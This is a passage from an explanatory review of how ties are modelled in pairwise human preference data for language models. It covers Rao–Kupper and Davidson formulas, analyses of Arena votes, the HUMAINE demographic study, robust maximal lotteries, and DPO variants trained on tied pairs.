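| 2 | Rao–Kupper | 0.711 | 0.246 | 0.043 |
| 2 | Davidson | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 |

Ties become rarer as the margin grows in both models, but much faster in Rao and Kupper's. The models also disagree about how to estimate the margin from votes. Suppose the true margin is 1, or 174 points on the Elo scale:

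| If ties follow | Margin when ties are dropped | Margin with half-wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each model underestimates the margin in both cases, while dropping ties distorts it only under Rao and Kupper's model. The best way to treat ties therefore depends on how voters decide to declare one.

If ν is the same for all pairs, neither model can distinguish a pair that everyone finds equal from a pair that splits voters evenly. Suppose two pairs of language models get 100 votes each. The votes on the first pair are all ties, and the votes on the second split 50 to 50 with no ties. Both pairs get a margin of zero, and the best shared ν predicts 50% ties for each, although the actual rates are 100% and 0%. Distinguishing them requires a tie parameter that can vary from pair to pair.

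### Fitting these models to Arena votes

In December 2024, Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of the Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson models to 1.37 million Arena comparisons, of which 20.4% were ties. Versions with a single tie parameter for all pairs still had prediction errors of 10–20%.

Ameli and colleagues gave each pair of models its own threshold. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs, many with few votes, and estimating every threshold separately would be unreliable, so they calculated each pair's threshold from a few numbers for each of the two models. This fitted the observed ties much better. They also allowed for correlations between models' performances, but Bakshi and colleagues describe the results on votes held out from fitting as mixed.

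The tie rate of 20.4% is well below the 30–40% in the datasets that Tang and colleagues used. The likely reason is that Ameli and colleagues left out votes for "both are bad". The counts support this. Bakshi and colleagues used a public log of 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024, and Ameli and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of the same log:

| | Ameli and colleagues | Bakshi and colleagues |
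|---|---|---|
| All votes | 1.37 million | 1.80 million |
| Votes with a winner | 1.09 million | At least 1.14 million |
| Ties of any kind | 0.28 million | At most 0.66 million |

Ameli and colleagues' data and the later log have nearly the same number of votes with a winner, but the later log has up to 0.38 million more ties. If Ameli and colleagues had only stopped collecting earlier, they would have proportionally fewer votes of both kinds. The missing ties are probably the "both are bad" votes. If so, these votes may be more common than ordinary ties.

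The difference affects any tie model fitted to the data. If equally good models tie 20.4% of the time, Davidson's ν is 0.26, and if they tie 37% of the time, it is 0.59. Excluding "both are bad" lets an analyst measure how often voters find two acceptable responses equal, but ignores hundreds of thousands of people who were dissatisfied with both. Merging the two kinds of tie includes those people but hides whether voters who chose a tie were satisfied. In HUMAINE, a study described in the next section, the tie rate also differs by voters' age and by the question asked.

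### Do ties mean that two models are equally good?

Tang and colleagues tested the half-win convention by removing it. They used three sets of votes from Arena: 106,000 on text conversations with 55 models, 24,000 on 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 on 17 models that answer questions about images. They went through the votes in order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a tie when the two models' expected results were close enough, and a win for one of the models otherwise.

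The researchers tested four rating systems, first updating the ratings after every vote and then skipping the updates after ties. Predictions of ties still counted towards accuracy in both versions.

| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy from ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Elo, from chess | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated after each vote | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2, which also tracks uncertainty | 0.7% |
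| TrueSkill, from video games | 0.5% |

The absolute gains are small. With Bradley–Terry ratings, accuracy in predicting the search votes rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Random guessing among the three outcomes would be right about a third of the time.

But the experiment has good controls. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen updates made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using fewer votes. Tang and colleagues also chose the cutoff for predicting a tie to suit the version that updates after ties, which slightly disadvantaged the version that ignores them. When they varied the cutoff, ignoring ties improved predictions of ties as well as of wins and losses.

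They conclude that ties mostly reflect the prompt and do not show that two models are equally good. The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because ignoring ties could improve predictions even if ties did indicate similar ability. Under Davidson's model, ties are most common between equally good models, yet dropping them gives the correct difference in ability, while counting each tie as half a win for each model gives a difference that is too small.

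But shrunken margins can't explain the whole gain. Predicting which of two models will win depends only on their order, which stays the same if all margins shrink by the same proportion. Those predictions also improved, by a median of 0.7%, when the ratings excluded ties, so some ties must have been moving models into the wrong order.

The analysis of rating gaps covers all 106,000 text votes. As mentioned earlier, ties were hardly more common between models with similar ratings. Only in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps was the risk of a tie lower, by 4–11%. Both classical models predict that ties become rarer as the gap grows, but the predicted change is small for most realistic gaps. Suppose equal models tie 35% of the time:

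| Rating gap | Tie rate, Rao–Kupper | Tie rate, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 35% | 35% |
| 100 points | 33% | 34% |
| 200 points | 26% | 32% |

For a rating gap of 200 points, Davidson's model predicts a tie rate 10% lower, in relative terms, than for equally rated models. That is within the range that Tang and colleagues observed for the largest gaps. Rao and Kupper's model predicts a fall of about a quarter. The data may therefore count against a strict threshold rule more than against the idea that closer models tie more often. The comparison is only rough, because Tang and colleagues group the gaps by percentile, not by size in points.

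The evidence about prompts is more limited, because GPT-4.1 rated only 3,000 of them for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Ties were more common only among prompts rated 0 on either scale. They were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts than on others, so if 35% of votes on other prompts are ties, the rate on the easiest ones is 48%. Voters would still pick a winner just over half the time, perhaps because they prefer one response's style.

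Tang and colleagues report no comparison of GPT-4.1's ratings with human ratings. The ratings may also reflect something else about a prompt, such as its length or the kind of person who would write it. The 3,000 votes were also divided among six levels of each rating. If 300 were at the lowest level of difficulty, that group's tie rate would be uncertain by nearly six percentage points either way.

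One explanation for ties on very easy questions is that almost any model gets them right. Checking whether both responses in tied votes were correct would test this. Separating ordinary ties from votes for "both are bad" would also test it, since easy prompts should produce more ordinary ties and hard prompts more "both are bad" votes. The risk of a tie on the hardest prompts did not differ significantly from average when both kinds were counted together. This could mean that difficulty stops mattering, or that a fall in ordinary ties cancels out a rise in "both are bad" votes.

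### Votes between related models

Bakshi and colleagues take another approach to ties and ask what happens when the two models are near-copies. Choice theorists have long expected such comparisons to be unusual. In an example by the economist Gérard Debreu, two of the options are recordings of the same piece of music. A listener comparing them attends only to the few details that differ, so even a slightly better recording may win often. When either recording is compared with a different kind of music, the result depends mainly on the listener's taste.

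Using the log of 1.8 million votes, they sorted pairs of models by how closely related they were: two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, or two models from the same lab. They then added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A) = σ(k × d)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A larger k means votes are more one-sided than the models' ratings imply. At k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

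After dropping ties, Bakshi and colleagues estimated k at 1.37 for versions, 1.26 for sizes and 1.12 for models from the same lab. For example, the larger of two Llama 3 models won 64.7% of their 7,797 direct comparisons that had a winner, but the two models' results against other models implied that it would win only 60.3%.

Related models also tied more often. Ties made up 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Most of this gap remained among pairs with similar differences in rating. When voters did choose a winner, they agreed more on which model it was if the two were related.

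Rao and Kupper's model can account for both findings if voters judge near-copies with less noise. Less noise makes a small real difference easier to notice, but it also means that voters' impressions of the difference fall within the threshold for a tie more often. If equally good, unrelated models tie 35% of the time, reducing the noise by a factor of 1.37 raises the tie rate to 46%, and reducing it by a factor of 1.26 raises the rate to 43%, close to the observed 44% and 43%. This calculation ignores differences in rating gaps, and Bakshi and colleagues leave fitting a threshold model for later work.

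The estimates of k depend on the treatment of ties:

| Treatment of ties | Two versions | Two sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson's model, ordinary ties only | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Davidson's model, all ties | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Half-wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each model hides much of the effect, because related models tie more often and each tie brings their ratings closer. Suppose a model wins 65% of the votes that have a winner. If 35% of all votes are ties, as between unrelated models, it leads by 69 points. If 44% are ties, as between versions of the same model, it leads by 59. A developer comparing a new version with the old one would see a smaller improvement simply because the versions are similar.

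The evidence for the effect is good but comes from few models. The largest multiplier comes from 17 pairs of versions in 12 model families, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.76. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together, these differ from 1 by more than chance would explain, but the estimates for individual relationships are uncertain. When Bakshi and colleagues applied corrections learned from the 2024 votes to the 2025 votes, they could not show that the corrections improved predictions of the winner.

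Correcting for related models barely changes the overall ranking. No model moved by more than 8 points, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The correction improved predictions of held-out votes by only about 0.1%, and nearly all of that gain came from predicting ties better. For a developer comparing two versions of a model, collecting direct votes between them is more useful than correcting the ratings. In simulations, about 260 direct votes with a winner were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

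### Equal ratings with and without agreement

Two models can have equal ratings because they write nearly the same thing, in which case many votes will be ties, or because they write quite differently and each wins half the time. The tie rate can help distinguish these cases. Bakshi and colleagues found that models whose responses used more similar wording also tied more often, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.43 across pairs.

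As with PRISM's rankings, the second case could arise even if everyone had the same tastes, for example if one model is better at programming and the other at poetry.

Taste could also explain the one-sided votes between related models. Suppose one lab's models are brief and another's are chatty, and half the voters prefer each style. Votes between the two labs' models will split almost equally, even if one model is somewhat better. Style matters less between two models from the same lab, so the better one wins more clearly. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that Arena's data can't separate this explanation from the one about noise.

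Their reanalysis of PRISM, in which each participant rated several replies to the same prompt, fits either explanation. After adjustment for each model's average rating, ratings correlated at 0.50 between two versions of the same model and at 0.14 between unrelated models. A participant who liked one version's reply more than most people did tended to like the other's more too. Participants may have a lasting taste for that kind of model, or the two replies to that prompt may simply have been similar. PRISM contains just two pairs of versions, so the 0.50 figure is imprecise.

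Even without ties, populations with different preferences can produce the same ranking. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, a to f, and two populations of voters. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, there are ten different orders, each held by 10% of people. In both populations, 60% of people prefer the alphabetically earlier model in any given pair, so Bradley–Terry produces the same ranking for both, with a first and f last.

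Suppose a user tries the top three models in the ranking, a, b and c. Everyone in the second population has their favourite among these models, but 40% of people in the first population like these three least.

Knowing which votes came from the same person would help tell the two populations apart. Of the people who prefer a to b, all also prefer b to c in the first population, but only half do in the second. More votes without this information would not help, and neither would a tie button, since nobody in the example is indifferent. The public Arena log appears to contain this information, since Bakshi and colleagues grouped votes by voter when they calculated the uncertainty of their estimates.

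## HUMAINE: preferences and tie rates by age, ethnicity and politics

Arena's public votes don't include the voters' backgrounds, so an even split between two models could hide a division between younger and older people. Prolific, which runs the HUMAINE ranking, records each participant's age, ethnic group and political affiliation. It also asks five questions about every pair of models and allows a tie on each.

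### Design

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe a study of 28 language models with 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They recruited people from 22 groups: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, three political groups in the US and five in the UK. One person can belong to several groups.

Each participant chose a topic and talked with two anonymous models side by side. Every message went to both models, so a follow-up to one model's answer may fit the other's less well. Conversations had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. An automatic monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and the organisers removed those with three warnings, who made up less than 1.6% of the sample.

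The participant then answered "A", "B" or "tie" to five questions: which model did better on the task, on communication style, on the flow of the conversation, and on trust, ethics and safety, and which was better overall. The first four come from a pilot study in which 514 people rated models on 30 qualities. Many of those ratings were so closely correlated that Petrova and colleagues could not separate, for example, effectiveness from reasoning, so they merged the 30 qualities into four.

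HUMAINE has 119,890 answers from about 24,000 comparisons, with five answers per comparison and barely more than one comparison per participant. This is enough data to find differences between groups, but too little per person to tell whether someone's choices reflect stable preferences. MultiPref could be used for that because it has 225 judgments per annotator.

An algorithm chose which models to compare. It kept a running estimate of each model's skill within each of the 22 groups and favoured pairs whose result was hard to predict. Participants therefore compared closely matched models more often than they would have with random pairs.

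### The statistical model

HUMAINE uses Davidson's formula for ties, with additions for the participants' backgrounds. For each of the five questions, every language model has a general score θ. It also has an adjustment u for each age, ethnic and political group, which is positive if that group likes the model more than others do. The advantage of model A over model B for a particular participant is

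η = (θ_A − θ_B) + 0.58 × (sum of A's three adjustments − sum of B's three adjustments)

The factor 0.58 is 1/√3, which stops three sets of adjustments from counting for more than one set would. The three possible answers have these weights:

A: e^η

Tie: ν

B: e^(−η)

These match the weights given for Davidson's model in the section on Chatbot Arena, except that η is half the reward margin d and HUMAINE's ν is twice the ν used there.

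Suppose A's general score is 0.2 higher than B's, and equally good models tie 10% of the time (ν = 0.22). Here are two participants who differ only in age, with invented adjustments:

| | Participant aged 25 | Participant aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Age adjustment, A minus B | +0.30 | −0.40 |
| Ethnic adjustment, A minus B | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Political adjustment, A minus B | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Advantage η | 0.37 | −0.03 |
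| Prefers A | 61.5% | 43.6% |
| Tie | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Prefers B | 29.1% | 46.4% |

Each group supplied only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, spread over 28 models, so adjustments estimated separately would be very noisy. Petrova and colleagues use partial pooling, in which all the adjustments for age share one scale, τ, and those for ethnicity and for politics each have their own. The estimate of τ is large if the age groups differ consistently, which allows large age adjustments. Otherwise it is small, which pulls all the age adjustments towards zero. They start by assuming that τ averages 1/12. An adjustment of that size would turn an even split of wins into roughly 52 to 48, so larger adjustments need evidence from the data.

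The last step is to weight each group by its share of the census population. In the example, suppose people aged 35–54 have an age adjustment of +0.10, and the three age groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. The weighted average age adjustment is then −0.015, so A's overall lead hardly changes, even though the youngest and oldest participants prefer different models.

A model's published score is its expected number of points against the 27 others, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Counting a tie as half a win does less harm here than in Arena's ratings, because it happens only after the formula has treated ties as a separate outcome. It moves the scores closer together but can't change their order. An advantage of 0.3 gives a model 0.63 points on a question where equal models tie 10% of the time, and 0.55 points where they tie 65% of the time.

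This approach can recognise one kind of divided pair. If younger people prefer A and older people prefer B, the two groups get margins with opposite signs, whereas a pair that everyone finds equal gets a margin near zero in every group. But because ν is the same for every pair of models, a pair that people disagree about within each group, for reasons unrelated to age, ethnicity or politics, looks the same as one that everyone finds equal.

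### Rankings by group

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. To measure how far groups differ, Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank and averaged the differences:

| Groups compared | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

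The largest effect HUMAINE describes is for Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral. Among people aged 18 to 34, it ranked first in the US and second in the UK. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants than with younger ones, and ranked first among older participants in both countries.

Small differences in preference can produce shifts of this size. Many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change can move one of them past several others. If the 28 models' expected results were spread evenly between 35% and 65%, moving up or down one place would take a change of about one percentage point, and moving 2.8 places would take about three. Each model took part in roughly 130 to 190 comparisons per group, so its win rate in each group is uncertain by about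 four points before pooling.

Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the result on age. Ranks shifted about twice as far by age as by ethnicity or politics, and chance should affect all three kinds of groups about equally. However, partial pooling may exaggerate the contrast, because it shrinks adjustments, including their random errors, most where the groups differ least.

The order of ethnicity and politics is less certain. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, a longer account of an earlier release with 27 models, describes disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low, the reverse of the table's order. It also states that the differences between groups were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. A developer who wants the most popular model would therefore lose little by ignoring age, but one choosing between Magistral and a close competitor could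 choose differently for younger and older users.

The age difference may come partly from the topics participants chose, which were most often health (12.9% of conversations), sport (8.8%) and technology (8.1%). If older people asked about health more often, models that answer medical questions well would rank higher among them even if all ages had the same tastes. PRISM's regional rankings have the same problem. Prolific lists the interaction between topics and demographics as future work.

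### Ties by age

Participants aged 18 to 34 declared a tie on the overall winner in 9.7% of comparisons, and those aged 55 and over did so in 12.5%. Each age group made at least 3,700 comparisons, so this difference of 2.8 percentage points is about four times its standard error. Petrova and colleagues describe it as a 29% rise in indecisiveness, although someone who declares a tie may have firmly decided that the two models are equally good.

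It is more likely that older people declare a tie more readily when the difference is the same, or that their questions produce more ties, than that they saw less difference between the models. HUMAINE's formula allows for neither of the first two explanations, because people of all ages share the same ν. For the third to account for the gap, the age groups would have to differ greatly in how strongly they preferred one model over another. Even if older participants found every pair exactly equal and tied 12.5% of the time, younger participants with the same ν would have to prefer one model by about 83 to 17, leaving ties aside, to tie 9.7% of the time. Rao and Kupper's model would require 76 to 24. Typical preferences were probably much weaker than this, since the algorithm favoured close contests.

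Answers to the other questions might help us choose between these explanations. Ties on task performance rose from 32% among the youngest to 39% among the oldest, but ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% in every age group. Petrova and colleagues infer that older people find it harder to tell models apart on usefulness in particular. If they were merely quicker to choose "tie", ties should have risen on communication style as well.

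The contrast is weaker than it looks because communication style had fewer ties to begin with. If its tie rate was 17% in the youngest group and 20% in the oldest, the odds of a tie were 22% higher in the oldest group, compared with 36% higher for task performance and 33% higher for the overall winner. Much of that pattern could be explained by older participants being more willing to declare ties in general.

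Petrova and colleagues also used tie rates to check whether the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up, as their formula assumes. They predicted the tie rate for each combination of two groups by adding their separate effects, then measured how far the actual rate was from the prediction. These differences accounted for 7% to 41% of the variance between combinations in the US and 29% to 50% in the UK.

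The tie rates themselves varied little, although these percentages sound large. The largest departure in the US was 2.0 percentage points. The smallest combination there had about 170 comparisons, and chance alone produces errors of around 2.3 points in a sample of that size. The largest departure in the UK was 8.5 points, but some combinations were tiny. Only 26 comparisons came from Black supporters of the party Reform UK, so two or three votes could shift their tie rate by that much.

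The check also tests tie rates, but the adjustments describe which models a group prefers. Two groups can declare ties equally often while preferring opposite models. It therefore remains unknown whether, for example, being young affects preferences in the same way among Democrats and Republicans.

### Ties by question

The question mattered far more than the participant's age:

| Question | Share of ties |
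|---|---|
| Overall winner | 10% |
| Communication style and presentation | 17–20% |
| Core task performance and reasoning | 32–39% |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |

The ranges run across the age groups. The remaining question, about the flow of the conversation, falls between the overall winner and trust.

Participants gave all five answers about the same conversation, so the tie rates in the table imply a minimum share who declared a tie on one question but picked a winner overall. If 65% declared a tie on trust and 10% declared one overall, at least 55% picked an overall winner between models they considered equal on trust. Likewise, at least 22% of the youngest participants and 26% of the oldest picked an overall winner after declaring a tie on the task. A dataset that records only which response is better would count all of these as ordinary wins, even though the participant may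 have decided on tone or layout alone.

HUMAINE's 10% tie rate is also well below Arena's rates. HUMAINE has no button for "both are bad", and its participants talk to the models for longer before judging. They are also paid and may feel expected to make a clear choice. The tie rates therefore can't be used to tell which platform's models are closer in quality.

Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the 65% tie rate. The models may have become similar in safety, or the conversations may not have given participants much to judge it by. The tie rate would be 65% if 60% of conversations never touched on trust or ethics and always led to a tie, and the rest tied 12.5% of the time. It would also be 65% if every conversation touched on trust or ethics and participants found the two models equally trustworthy in 65% of them.

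They favour the second explanation in their discussion, and the topics make it plausible. Information-seeking made up 71.5% of the conversations, and someone who asks two chatbots for a recipe or a football result will usually see no ethical difference between their answers. Prolific also suggests that the question may not have applied to a large share of the conversations.

Neither account reports tie rates by topic, which would be the most direct test, although GPT-4.1 had already labelled each conversation with its subject. If trust ties were much rarer in conversations about health than about sport, that would support the second explanation. If they were equally common, the models might really be alike, or people might be unable to judge, because recognising unreliable medical advice takes medical knowledge in a way that noticing a cold tone does not.

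Prolific has since built evaluations that raise such matters deliberately. Its *Leaderboards* describes one with 904 scenarios that pressure models to be dishonest, manipulative or unsafe, and another in which practising clinicians check health advice. These could reveal differences that ordinary conversations miss. They don't settle why HUMAINE's participants declared ties, though, because the person who asked may not be able to see a difference that a clinician finds.

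In HUMAINE, a tie on trust can mean "both were trustworthy", "neither was", "I can't judge" or "it never came up". A separate "does not apply" button, like the "can't tell" button in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, would have helped distinguish these cases.

The high tie rate also leaves little information for ranking models on trust, since only about 8,400 of the 24,000 comparisons had a winner on that question. In an earlier account, Prolific reported that xAI's Grok 3 held a small lead and advised readers to treat it with caution. In the later paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first.

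### Who ran the study, and later results

Petrova and both co-authors work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants. Their main conclusion, that rankings need carefully recruited and representative samples, supports the company's business. But they released their data, so other researchers can recalculate the tie rates and rankings. They published the paper at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

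Reweighting to the census corrects for the size of each group, but not for which of its members take part. People over 55 who do online studies for money are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age. If so, HUMAINE may understate the difference between young and old.

HUMAINE covers only two countries, fewer than PRISM or Community Alignment. It recruited participants by age, ethnicity and politics but not by gender, education or income, although education made a difference in the MixDPO study.

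The 28 models date from 2025, and the ranking has since changed. Sinha (2025), in *Prolific in 2025*, reports that nearly 27,000 people had taken part by December, that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first, and that age was still the largest source of disagreement. Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, counts 54 models by July 2026. More than 2,000 people tested OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models in nearly 2,900 conversations within a day of their release. The core study still covers the US and the UK, according to Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals*.

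The December update suggests that the age finding does not depend on one set of models. The figures of 2.8 places and 9.7% to 12.5% describe the 2025 models and may have changed since.

### Groups that prefer opposite models

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often two groups prefer opposite models, which a shift in rank doesn't show. They used votes from Arena and HUMAINE, and they call it a preference reversal when most people in one group prefer model A to model B and most in another prefer B to A.

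Arena's data has no demographic information, so they grouped 37,109 votes on 23 models by the language of the prompt. These five pairs had the highest reversal rates:

| Models | Reversal rate | Groups preferring the first (votes) | Groups preferring the second (votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Opus 4 | 46.7% | Chinese (5), Polish (17), Russian (10) | English (54) |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 | 45.3% | Chinese (8), Polish (13), Russian (13) | English (64) |
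| Mistral Medium, Llama 4 Maverick | 44.3% | English (127) | Chinese (19), Polish (30), Russian (14) |
| o4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.9% | English (115) | Chinese (10), Polish (28), Russian (11) |
| Qwen3 30B, Sonnet 3.7 | 41.5% | Chinese (10), Polish (20) | English (64), Russian (8) |

The reversal rates match the chance that two votes, drawn at random from all the votes on a pair, come from language groups with opposite majorities. For the first pair, 54 of the 86 votes are English and 32 are not, so the chance is 2 × (54/86) × (32/86), or 46.7%. The rate can't exceed 50%, and it doesn't measure how many people disagree. It doesn't depend on the size of each majority, so it would be the same if every group were divided almost evenly.

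With so few votes, many of these majorities could be due to chance. If a coin toss decided each language group's majority, English would disagree with all three other languages for about one pair of models in eight, or about 32 of the 253 pairs that the 23 models form. Four of the five pairs in the table have this pattern, and Khalaf and colleagues selected them for their high reversal rates. A stronger test would look for the same reversals in a separate set of votes.

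For HUMAINE, Khalaf and colleagues used 15 models and grouped participants by ethnicity and then by political affiliation. They describe substantial differences between groups in both cases. They did not group participants by age, which Petrova and colleagues had found more divisive than either.

### Maximal lotteries

If groups prefer different models, any single ranking has to favour some of them. Khalaf and colleagues replace the ranking with a lottery, which gives each model a probability of being chosen. They build on the maximal lottery, an idea from the theory of voting:

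1. For each pair of models, take wins minus losses and divide by wins plus losses. A model that wins 80 votes and loses 20 has a margin of 0.6.
2. Imagine a game in which one player chooses a lottery and an opponent, who knows the probabilities, chooses any model.
3. Find the lottery that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent chooses. At least one always exists.

If one model beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, each gets a probability of one third. A Bradley–Terry ranking can't represent such a cycle, because it gives each model a single score.

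The maximal lottery uses the votes of all groups together, so it can still serve one group badly. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which has the best possible result in the group where it does worst. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. The first prefers A to B by 70 to 30, and the second prefers B to A by 60 to 40:

| Choice | Lowest win rate in either group, against either model |
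|---|---|
| Always A | 40% |
| Always B | 30% |
| A two-thirds of the time, B one-third | 43% |

Across both groups, A wins 55% of the votes, so the maximal lottery always chooses A. The robust lottery mixes A with the alternative and raises the guaranteed win rate from 40% to 43%.

On Arena's votes, the maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held out from the calculation, robust lotteries improved the result for the worst-served group and modestly worsened it for the best-served group, both among Arena's language groups and among HUMAINE's ethnic groups. Khalaf and colleagues also found that on Arena the gap in win rate between the votes used to build the lottery and the held-out votes fell from about 6 percentage points to about 2.

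If a company used the lottery to serve users, someone in the example who prefers B would get A two-thirds of the time. A company that knows which group a user belongs to would do better to offer each group its favourite, and one that doesn't could let people choose. The robust lottery is more useful for identifying a short list of models that together suit everyone reasonably well. It protects only the groups the analyst has defined, so disagreement within a group doesn't affect the result.

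Ties don't affect the margins either, because only wins and losses count. If 98 people find models A and B equal and 2 prefer A, the margin before smoothing is 1, the same as if all 100 had preferred A. Khalaf and colleagues apply smoothing to reduce the influence of such small counts. If all 100 choose a tie, the margin is zero, the same as if 50 had preferred A and 50 had preferred B.

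## Direct preference optimization with tied pairs

Meta discards pairs with similar responses before it trains a model with DPO. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping tied pairs in the training data. Ordinary DPO mostly did worse with tied pairs than without them. Two variants of DPO that give ties their own probability largely avoided this decline and changed the language model less. The results below come from a September 2024 preprint. They published a revised version in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

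### Making ties without annotators

People did not judge which pairs were tied in this experiment. For translation, the language model BLOOMZ-mt-7b wrote 32 English versions of each Chinese or French sentence. BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, then scored each version against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring versions became a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores became a tied pair. Since 32 translations make 496 possible pairs, the closest two usually have almost the same score. This gave about 16,000 clear and tied pairs for Chinese and about 800 for French.

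For summarization, Chen and colleagues used a dataset in which people had picked the better of two summaries. They trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on all of it with ordinary DPO and calculated the reward margin of every pair. For each text, they labeled the pair with the smallest margin a tie, which gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the data.

Every tied pair still had a nominal winner, either the translation with the slightly higher score or the summary the annotator had picked. Ordinary DPO trained on these pairs as if the winner were clearly preferred.

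BLEURT gives each translation a single score, so a tied pair of translations can't reflect disagreement between people. But a small margin between two summaries could mean either that the annotators saw little difference or that they contradicted each other on similar pairs. When Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in all of these tied summary pairs and trained again, the model's win rate against human-written summaries went from 58.6% to 60.9%. That difference is well within chance, so the direction of the labels hardly mattered. We would expect this whether the summaries were equally good or people were evenly divided over them.

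### How a tie acts on the reward margin

During training, each pair pushes its own reward margin d up or down, with a strength equal to the size of the loss's slope at the current margin. For a win under ordinary DPO, this strength is σ(−d), which shrinks as the margin grows but always stays positive. A tied pair with a nominal winner therefore keeps widening its margin, just as a clear pair does.

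The variants, DPO-RK and DPO-D, use the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas from the section on Chatbot Arena. The loss for a win is −log P(A), and the loss for a tie is −log P(tie). For a tie, the pushes are

DPO-RK: σ(η − d) − σ(η + d)

DPO-D: ½ × [P(B) − P(A)]

Both are zero when d = 0. They are negative when A is ahead and positive when B is ahead, so they always pull the margin back towards zero. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which means ν = 3 (η = 1.10) for DPO-RK and ν = 1 for DPO-D. With these values, the pushes are:

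| Current margin | Win, DPO | Win, DPO-RK | Win, DPO-D | Tie, DPO-RK | Tie, DPO-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.73 | +0.89 | +0.62 | +0.37 | +0.12 |
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | +0.52 | +0.38 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 2 | +0.12 | +0.29 | +0.27 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 4 | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.12 | −0.94 | −0.38 |

DPO-RK pulls a tied pair back about three times as hard as DPO-D.

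Training starts from the reference model, so every margin starts at zero and tied pairs have no effect at first. Once training on the clear pairs moves a tied pair's margin, the tied pair keeps the model closer to the reference.

Tied pairs have a weaker version of this effect in ordinary DPO. If the nominal winners are arbitrary, half of the pairs push towards one response by σ(−d) and half towards the other by σ(d). The average push is ½ − σ(d), which also moves the margin towards zero. In the Chinese experiment, ordinary DPO barely changed the margins of the tied pairs it trained on, and the margins of the clear pairs grew much less than they did without the tied pairs.

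### Task performance and distance from the reference model

Chen and colleagues trained many models with different values of β and measured each model's performance and KL divergence from the reference model. For summarization, they used the reward model PairRM to compare each model's summaries with human-written ones. PairRM gave eight test systems win rates 0.4 to 5.1 points higher than GPT-4 did, and ranked the systems similarly.

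The table shows each method's best result, with the KL divergence in brackets. Where several settings had the same score, it shows the one with the smallest KL divergence. The last column compares summarization models that stayed close to the reference.

| Training | Chinese, best BLEURT score | Summaries, best win rate | Summaries, win rate at a small KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 61.6 (0) | 37.5% (0) | – |
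| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 71.5% (57.1) | 59.0% (5.8) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 (18.2) | 69.5% (70.7) | 57.8% (7.6) |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (11.7) | 68.0% (12.5) | 65.6% (6.2) |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (13.3) | 71.5% (54.1) | 64.8% (6.8) |

Neither variant had a higher best score than ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, but both get similar results with less drift.

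Drift matters because a model can raise its score without translating better. The table leaves out one Chinese run, trained only on clear pairs with β = 0.1. It had the highest BLEURT score, 67.7, and a KL divergence of 174, but its translations were repetitive and three times as long as the references. Its score on COMET, another automatic measure of translation quality, was well below the original model's. Chen and colleagues found that raising β, or adding tied pairs with DPO-RK or DPO-D, could prevent this on Chinese.

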